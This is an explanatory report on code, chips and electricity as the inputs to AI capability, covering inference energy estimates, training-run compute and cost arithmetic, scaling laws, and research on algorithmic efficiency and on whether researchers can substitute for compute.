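# Code, Chips and Power: The Three Inputs to AI and Why Compute Is Treated as a Strategic Resource

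## The three inputs and where the model comes from

In the three-input model, what an AI system can do depends on code, chips and power. Code means the algorithms, training methods and software that turn data and calculation into a working system. Chips are the specialised semiconductors that do the calculating, and power is the electricity that runs and cools them. Chips and power together provide compute, which can mean either the calculation itself or the installed capacity to do it.

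AI needs all three inputs, so whoever can grant, limit or monitor access to one has some leverage over the people who hold the other two. A company with excellent software still cannot train a large model without chips, and the chips cannot run without electricity. The United States has acted on similar reasoning since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

### One question to a chatbot

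An ordinary request to a chatbot uses all three inputs. The request goes to a data centre that holds a language model, which is a file of numbers called weights (or parameters). Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it to produce an answer is called inference. The software splits the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and computes the reply one token at a time. Each new token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. Engineers count these steps in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts.

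*How much energy does ChatGPT use*, published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2025, estimates the computation needed for a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed that it uses 100 billion weights per token. A reply of 500 tokens, about 400 words, then takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a hundred trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time outside Google, can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so one chip at full speed would need a tenth of a second. In practice, chips sit idle while numbers move in and out of memory. Epoch AI guessed that inference runs at about a tenth of maximum speed, which raises the time to one second.

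The last step is to work out the electricity used. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but including its share of the power used by the servers and the building raises the figure to about 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed an average draw of 70 per cent of that, or about 1,050 watts. One second at that rate uses about 0.3 watt-hours, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for just under two minutes.

GPT-4o is now an old system, and several steps in this estimate are guesses, but direct measurement has given a similar figure. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth and colleagues (2025) metered Google's own machines and found that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours. Their total covers the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory around them, idle machines held in reserve, and the building's overhead. The AI chips account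 for only 58 per cent of it, according to Bahi (2026) in *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates of this sort.

Bahi's reference value for the energy used by a short chat answer is 0.34 watt-hours. The value is 4.7 watt-hours for a reasoning answer, where the language model writes out long hidden working before it replies, and 150 for one task given to a coding agent, a program that calls the language model many times. The last two figures are less certain, because nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from one modelling study, and analysts inferred the energy use of coding agents from usage logs rather than measuring it. Still, a gap of more than 400 times between a chat answer and an agent's task is unlikely to be an artefact. By Bahi's conversion, a billion people each using 24 watt-hours a day would draw an average of one gigawatt, about the output of a large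 nuclear reactor. Ten short chat answers per person per day would therefore take about a seventh of that reactor's output, while one coding task per person per day would take about six reactors.

Before a language model can reply to anyone, its developer has to train it, which means running enormous quantities of text through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. A recent training run at the frontier, meaning for the most capable systems of the day, takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026). That is about a trillion times the 10¹⁴ FLOP used for a single reply. If everyone on Earth did one of those calculations every second, the run would take some 400 million years. Companies spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips to finish it in a reasonable time. The final run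 accounts for only a small part of the compute used to develop a model, since experiments, failed approaches and abandoned versions use many times as much.

### From the AI triad to code, chips and power

Computer scientists have long divided machine learning into three parts that did not include electricity. In 2018, OpenAI named algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the factors behind progress in AI in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Its researchers concentrated on compute because they could measure it. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase.

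Ben Buchanan brought this division into national security policy. In a 2020 paper for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, Buchanan named the three parts "the AI triad" and summarized them in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The paper's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of that year. The company's engineers had filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed an algorithm with 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, and run it on high-performance computers for days.

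The triad gives data, algorithms and compute equal weight, but Buchanan complained the same summer in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, that policymakers neglected compute. They talked a great deal about algorithms and about data, which many speeches called the "new oil", but treated compute as a dull commodity, perhaps because few people need to know how fast their laptops are. Buchanan thought these priorities were backwards, because compute was the only one of the three in which the United States and its allies held a structural advantage. China had plenty of data and good algorithms, but it imported 84 per cent of its chips, and Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment. Buchanan therefore wanted Washington to consider export controls on chips or on the machines that make them,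 but warned that cutting off Western chips might in the long run help China build its own industry.

Buchanan joined the White House the next year and worked on the October 2022 controls. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the conviction that computing power was "the fulcrum" came from the scaling laws, the finding that AI performance improves predictably as compute grows.

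Buchanan's 2020 essay attributes the growth of compute to faster chips, more chips working in parallel and chips designed for machine learning. It does not mention electricity, which was a reasonable omission at the time. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that much hardware puts little demand on a grid. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, by Buchanan's figures, so a frontier run in 2026 involves some 300 times as much arithmetic. Chips have become more efficient, but not by enough to offset that increase. Epoch AI estimated that training runs of GPT-4o's generation each drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months, enough to supply around 20,000 American homes. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier system has roughly doubled every year. By mid-2026 AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide,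 comparable to the peak demand of New York state.

Individual sites have grown in step. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, describes a move from data centres that need tens of megawatts to projects of a gigawatt or more, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Loads of that size need permission to connect to an existing grid. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies have run short of grid connections and have installed gas turbines on their own sites to get round the problem. The price of electricity matters much less because it is small next to the price of the chips, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too. Ostrovsky expects American supply to keep up with demand, but the difficulty is getting enough electricity to the right place by the time the chips arrive.

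There was also a geopolitical reason to start counting chips and electricity separately. The United States and its allies lead in chips, but China produces far more electricity than the United States, and a single entry for "computing power" hides that difference. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan was calling energy "another fulcrum of competition".

The three-input model splits the triad's computing power into chips and electricity, and drops data. "Code, chips and power" is a summary label for the result and has no known inventor. Several similar lists, each slightly different, circulated in Washington in 2025. Gruetzemacher and Harter, in *Maintaining U.S. AI Dominance via Prioritizing Semiconductors, Energy, & Security*, a submission to the White House that year, listed four components: semiconductors, energy, security and algorithms. RAND's *Strategic Imperatives in the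 U.S.-China Technology Race* (2025) lists power, hardware and engineering expertise. Ostrovsky's overview most clearly connects the older triad to the newer lists. It repeats Buchanan's sentence about computing power, algorithms and data nearly word for word, then adds that the entire process needs energy.

### Stacks and cakes

Technology companies usually prefer to describe AI as a stack of layers, each resting on the one below. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's version in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the US Senate in May 2025. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which includes chips, land, electricity and network connections. The platform layer above it holds the AI models and the data that feeds them, and applications such as ChatGPT are on top. Smith described how the layers help finance one another. As customers adopt applications, the market grows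 and attracts investment in more infrastructure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) has brought the stack into official use, and it also begins with hardware.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, cuts the stack more finely. At a public event in Washington on 3 December 2025, in the transcript CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Huang called AI "a five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Electricity has a layer to itself here, as it has a place of its own in the three-input model. Huang then went up the cake comparing the United States with China:

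- Energy: China has twice as much.
- Chips: the United States is "generations ahead".
- Infrastructure: an American data centre takes about three years from breaking ground to a working AI supercomputer, and China builds much faster.
- Models: the best American ones lead by about six months, but China is well ahead in open-source models, which anyone can download.
- Applications: the Chinese public is far more welcoming to AI, so China may put it to use sooner.

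These are round numbers that Huang gave in conversation. His company sells the second layer and was arguing at the same event against giving up the Chinese market. The borders between the layers are also loose. Earlier in the conversation, Huang had described infrastructure as "basically software", then added land, buildings and finance to it. The later written version, *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026), describes infrastructure as mostly land, power delivery, cooling, construction and networking, and calls energy "the binding constraint" on the whole system.

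A stack of this kind describes an industry, including its customers. The three-input model stops at the working AI system, and its "code" category combines the software on the chips with the AI models above it, which Huang separates.

### What the model is for

People use the three-input model to work out which input is scarce and who controls it. For example, a company with a one-gigawatt site can run about 670,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's figure of 1,500 watts per chip. If the company owns a million, it lacks the power to run a third of them, and another delivery from Nvidia would not help. Whoever decides on grid connections then has leverage over the company. If it owns only 300,000, it has spare electricity, and the leverage belongs to those who make chips, sell them or license their export. Better code helps in either case because the same equipment can serve more requests.

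Analysts do the same with countries, though they ask different questions. In *The Weakest Link*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to identify the input most likely to hold the United States back. It called energy a "strategic rate-limiter" and judged that America leads in electricity for data centres at present, but that China's larger energy base, central planning and control of key materials may let it grow further. Gruetzemacher and Harter looked for areas where spending can secure a lasting lead. They chose semiconductors and energy, as well as security, because investment in established technology leads to dominance in those areas. They expected any country's lead in algorithms to stay small, so they advised restraint there.

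The three-input model leaves out much that AI needs, notably data, talent and capital, and critics would add the ability to put AI to use. Smith called data the fuel of AI, and thought a shortage of people, including electricians and pipefitters, was perhaps the biggest single obstacle to building American data centres. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in that fiscal year alone. The model can account for these other needs only through their effects. For example, a shortage of electricians would show up as a site that gets its power late, and a shortage of money as chips that a company never ordered.

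## How code, chips and power combine to produce AI capability

A training run converts electricity into computation, and software determines how much capability the computation yields. Three formulas cover the process:

- Total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time
- Energy = chips × power per chip × time
- Effective compute = total FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Power per chip includes overhead such as cooling. Algorithmic efficiency compares a training method with an older one. If the new method reaches the same result with half the computation, its efficiency is 2, and each FLOP is equivalent to two under the older method. Researchers call the product of computation and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute" because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, better software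 has the same effect as a larger compute budget. Better training data also has this effect, so estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include it.

### A 100-day training run

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). This unit, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* uses for its counts, expresses any mix of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3. To keep the sums simple, take all 100,000 to be real H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Assume that the run achieves 40 per cent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

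100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is three to four times Ostrovsky's round figure for a frontier run. If the company's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is about 10²⁷ FLOP by that year's standards.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,275 watts per H100 and adds about 14 per cent for network switches and other equipment, which brings the figure to 1,450 watts. Cooling and electrical losses add another 14 per cent on average in Epoch AI's model of data-centre costs, for a total of about 1,660 watts per chip, a little more than the 1,500 in the older estimate for GPT-4o. The cluster therefore uses about 400 million kilowatt-hours in 100 days, as much as 38,000 American homes use in a year. That electricity costs $33 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industrial price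 in the same cost model.

This calculation assumes that every chip draws its full rated power throughout. The cost model assumes that a site draws 71 per cent of its capacity on average, which would lower the bill to $24 million. The 71 per cent measures electrical load, whereas the 40 per cent in the FLOP formula measures arithmetic. A chip that is waiting for data does no arithmetic but still draws power.

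The hardware costs far more than the electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates that a typical site needs $30 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt of server power. At that rate, the servers in this example, which draw 127.5 megawatts, would cost about $3.8 billion including their network. The electricity bill is less than 1 per cent of that.

That comparison makes electricity look cheaper than it is, because the hardware can be reused for the next run. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the purchase over the equipment's life by charging 24 per cent of the price each year, including financing costs. On that basis, using the hardware for a hundred days costs about $250 million, and electricity adds 13 per cent. For a whole one-gigawatt site, the model's inputs imply that electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the $8.5 billion total.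 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the servers' share at 60 per cent.

### Why cheap power can still be the limit

A company pays for the kilowatt-hours it uses, but it also needs permission to draw enough megawatts from the grid at once to cover the hottest hour of the year. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and losses at peak add 40 per cent to the load of the computing equipment, so the 100,000 H100s need a connection of about 200 megawatts.

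Leaving chips idle while they wait for a power connection is expensive. By the figures above, the hardware costs $2.5 million a day whether or not it runs, while the electricity costs $0.33 million. Doubling the price of electricity for the whole run would cost the company $33 million, about as much as leaving the cluster idle for 13 days, so it would rather pay double than wait two weeks for a connection. This is why CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* organises its analysis around "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get the electricity it needs. Companies can sometimes shorten the wait by spending more. According to Ostrovsky, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days.

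Economists often measure an input's importance by its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI research. If a firm buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, 1 per cent more of an input that takes 7 per cent of the budget adds 0.07 per cent to output. But the rule depends on the firm being able to buy as much as it likes at the going price. When a utility has no more power to sell this year, an extra megawatt is worth far more to the firm than its price, and the 7 per cent share is a poor measure of the utility's leverage.

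### How OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its computing capacity over several years in units of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Power (GW) | Capacity (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 520 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 640 |
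| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,740,000 | 920 |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Power grew 9.5-fold, and computing per watt grew about 1.8-fold (9.5 × 1.8 ≈ 17), so most of the growth came from using more equipment. The gain per watt came from newer chips. Nvidia's GB200, part of the Blackwell generation that went on sale around the end of 2024, does the work of about 2.5 H100s but draws only 1.4 times as much power as one H100.

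The split is approximate. OpenAI did not disclose which chips it uses, so Epoch AI assumed that each year's additions matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. The 1.8 follows from that assumption rather than from measurement. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because a reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put the growth in power between 8-fold and 13-fold. As a check, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing. The result for 2025, 1.64 million H100e, was close to the figure in the table, but the result for 2024 was about 30 per cent higher.

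The table also leaves out code. Better methods would raise growth in effective compute well above 17-fold, but estimates of their contribution are very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold.

The 100-day run would have occupied less than 6 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. About half of the company's compute that year went to inference and the rest to research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of the company's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

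### What compute buys: scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into it. Performance in the best-known ones means loss, a score for how badly a language model predicts the next token. Loss falls with training compute C as a power law:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to small runs. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, an 11 per cent cut. Each further 11 per cent cut takes another tenfold increase in compute, so progress becomes increasingly expensive. But because the relationship is predictable, a company can use small runs to estimate what a large one will achieve before it orders the chips.

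In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed power laws in model size, amount of training data and compute, across several orders of magnitude. They advised developers with more compute to enlarge the model faster than the data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found in the Chinchilla paper, named after its model, that the two should grow at the same pace (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026).

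Developers must choose how to divide compute between model size and text because training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. The example's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with one trillion weights on 58 trillion tokens, or one with two trillion weights on 29 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model ten times as large and ten times as much text. The three-input model leaves out data, but a developer who runs out of good text can no longer follow the rule. Neither team tested its formulas on larger runs than the ones it had fitted. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did so in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues still treat Chinchilla as the basic model for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text.

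Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a tenfold increase in training compute raises a model's score by about 15 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

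#### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This stage once used little compute relative to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for it, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its next reasoning model, o3.

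Khatri's team spent over 400,000 chip-hours to find out how performance grows at this stage. They trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and tracked the share of unseen problems that it solved. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

gain = maximum gain × 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

M is the amount of compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, three times M delivers three-quarters of the gain and nine times M delivers 90 per cent. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The model's results stayed close to the prediction.

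Most of the software changes tested affected only how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling itself. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent of problems solved, a gap that no number of additional chips would have closed at the old precision. However, scores level off partly because of how they are measured, since no model can solve more than 100 per cent of a fixed set of problems. A harder set would leave more room to improve.

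Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared game-playing programs using Elo ratings, which are used in chess and have no fixed maximum. In two video games, each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the program with more compute wins about four games in five. Formulas fitted to small runs predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute. But in one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and the team doubts that every reinforcement-learning task has a scaling law. Cunningham and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning scaling laws for language models remain largely unpublished.

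#### Inference-time compute

A developer can also use more compute on each answer. Compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, so 12,000 tokens of reasoning take 24 times as much as a 500-token reply. The developer can also run several attempts and keep the best, or run many agents in parallel.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly compare the benefit of a better model with that of running more copies of the existing one. By the figures they use, one extra ECI point is worth 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, so it helps as much as running two to four times as many copies. They warn that the underlying estimates date from 2023 and come from separate studies with different tasks. Whatever the exact rate, a company pays for training once and for inference at every request, so it makes sense to train heavily when millions of people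 will use the model and to spend more on inference for a few very hard problems.

### Can one input replace another?

An input gives its owner leverage only if other people cannot easily do without it. A company has few ways to make up for a shortage within a finished data centre, but it has more options if it has more time. A company with 50,000 H100s can complete the same run in 200 days. A company short of power can buy GB200s, which need about 57 per cent as much electricity as H100s for the same peak computing. A company that outgrows its local grid can divide a run among several sites. Ostrovsky points out that frontier training could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can generate, and expects companies to link distant data centres by fibre-optic cable.

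The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that neither electricity nor chips will stop the growth of training compute before 2030. Existing trends imply training runs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, and the report estimates that chip production could support 100,000 times. It describes continued investment as less certain. This forecast covers the whole industry, but a single company or country can run short of an input even when global supply is ample.

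Whether code can replace chips depends on which formula is right. Effective compute is a product, so doubling algorithmic efficiency is as good as doubling the chips, and either can make up for a lack of the other. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative in which the scarcer input sets the limit:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose algorithmic efficiency (A) is 4 and training compute (T) is 2, in arbitrary units. The ordinary product is 8, and doubling A raises it to 16. The alternative gives 4, and doubling A leaves it at 4 because the developer lacks the compute to exploit the better algorithm. Doubling T instead raises the alternative's result to 16.

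There is evidence that real algorithms behave partly this way. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Epoch AI reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against the simple product. Epoch AI is more cautious because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates the trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Researchers may also have found methods that work best at large scale because their employers kept buying more chips. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work well on small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest academic laboratories already do to some extent.

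### Can research effort replace compute?

Better code comes from research, which also uses compute. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers have to run large experiments to identify these ideas. If clever researchers can manage with fewer experiments, then talent, or AI systems that do research, can make up for a shortage of chips. Otherwise the shortage slows improvements to the code as well.

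Economists measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and at zero the laboratory needs them in fixed proportions. The table below shows how much the elasticity matters when the number of researchers grows and compute stays fixed. It uses the standard formula with equal weight on researchers and compute.

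| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | about 30 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) produced both the top and the bottom of this range from the same data. It used headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The elasticity was 2.58 when compute was measured in FLOP. It was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when compute was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which assumes that testing an idea takes a larger run as models grow.

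The contradiction comes from two ways of measuring the price of compute. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary over the decade, and the laboratories shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. But frontier models grew so fast that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. By the second measure, the laboratories spent more on the input whose price was rising, which suggests that they had no substitute for it.

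The data cannot settle which view is right. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Since they calculated research compute from training compute, the same numbers appear on both sides of the near-frontier regression. They acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. A constant error would have little effect on the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe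 the findings as "inconclusive" in their 2026 review.

Other papers cover the middle of the table. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which even unlimited research labour speeds up progress only about 30-fold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses a baseline elasticity of 1 and estimates that compute accounts for two-thirds of research input at a frontier laboratory. Extra researchers then contribute only a third as much as they would with matching compute. By its figures for OpenAI, doubling research labour alone would improve algorithmic efficiency by about a quarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks within research as complements, so tasks only humans can do hold back the rest. But it focuses on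 when AI can replace human researchers and deliberately leaves out experimental compute.

A tenfold increase in research labour has a similar effect whether the elasticity is 1 or 0.83, but a very different effect if it is near zero. Zero seems too pessimistic, given that Khatri's team raised a performance ceiling by changing the precision of one layer. Full substitution is also hard to believe, since laboratories put so much of their compute into experiments.

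AI systems now do some AI research, which turns inference compute into better code. Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI increased the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference 100-fold in the first half of 2026. They also describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while money spent on human researchers kept producing improvements. The agents' results come from a single run.

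By the same review's rough calculation, AI-driven research could keep progress accelerating without more chips or people only if each extra ECI point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent per point since early 2025. The review considers that report too generous, but it also expects the gain per point to be rising.

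Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. The most direct test, randomly assigning different amounts of compute and staff to research teams, would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

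## Code: what algorithms contribute and how far they can be controlled

A compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement in code by how much compute it saves. Suppose an old training method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. The gain is 4, since the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

The gain may differ for smaller runs. If the old method reaches an easier target with 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is only 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, whereas earlier work mostly used a single number. This dependence on compute affects how far better code can make up for a shortage of chips.

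### What algorithms contributed from 2012 to 2023

The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the size, the amount of training text, the date and the loss on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law with one addition:

loss = A / (effective weights)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

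"Effective" means that each weight and each token of training text counts for more each year, and the fit estimates how fast. If the value of a weight and the value of a token each doubled every 16 months, effective compute, which depends on their product, would double every eight months. The team found a similar rate, with the compute needed to reach a given loss halving about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months).

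Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The figure is rough, since halving the required compute every eight months for eleven years would give about 90,000-fold, and the ends of the interval would give 700-fold and 90 million-fold. Physical compute grew about 10 million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues concluded that it contributed more to better performance than algorithms did. Their estimate covers only pretraining.

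Another weakness of the method is that it attributes to time any improvement that model size and data do not explain. The training compute of notable models was also growing about fourfold a year, so if newer methods work better in larger runs, the formula counts an effect of size as an effect of time. Gundlach's team cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

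### Taking the gains apart

Gundlach's team, most of them at MIT, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. In a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights, they replaced a modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the gains were small. The largest of these, 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the weights during training, gave a gain of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer, gave 1.17. The schedule that sets the size of each weight adjustment made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

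These gains also overlap. When the team reversed four of the changes at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, less than the 3.55-fold loss expected from the separate results. They then compared the modern Transformer with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer's measured advantage was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the individual gains. The team suspects that modern components depend on one another, so that an old part does worse in a new design than in its original setting. Even with published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total gain was about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

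In a second set of experiments, the team looked for the missing gains at larger scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, an estimate of the part no model can remove because text is unpredictable, and fitted power laws to the rest. Ten times the compute cut the remaining loss by 19 per cent for the Transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, in line with the pattern that Epoch AI reports. The fitted curves put the ratio at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017. A Transformer with 2017-era components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later refinements mostly gave the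 same modest saving at every scale.

The other change whose gain depended on scale was the switch from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The team calculated this gain from published formulas. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute near the sizes his team tested but becomes increasingly wasteful at larger sizes.

Extending both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model of 2023, gives the following totals:

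| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed total, a share calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is about 6.5 times smaller than the historical estimate.

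This is a long extrapolation from small models. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017, and the reconstruction extends the curves by four to five orders of magnitude. When the team varied the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. They found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on training data and left it out of the 3,360. The two large changes dominated in every variation they tried, which makes that finding safer than the total.

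Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with the same method, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, which indicates no progress. A fast historical trend can therefore appear even during a period in which nobody finds a better method.

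### Who gains when methods depend on scale

Suppose one laboratory has 100 times as much compute as another. By the fits above, the removable part of its loss is 27 per cent lower than the other's if both use LSTMs and 35 per cent lower if both use Transformers. Switching to Transformers helps both laboratories, but it also makes the larger one's extra compute more useful.

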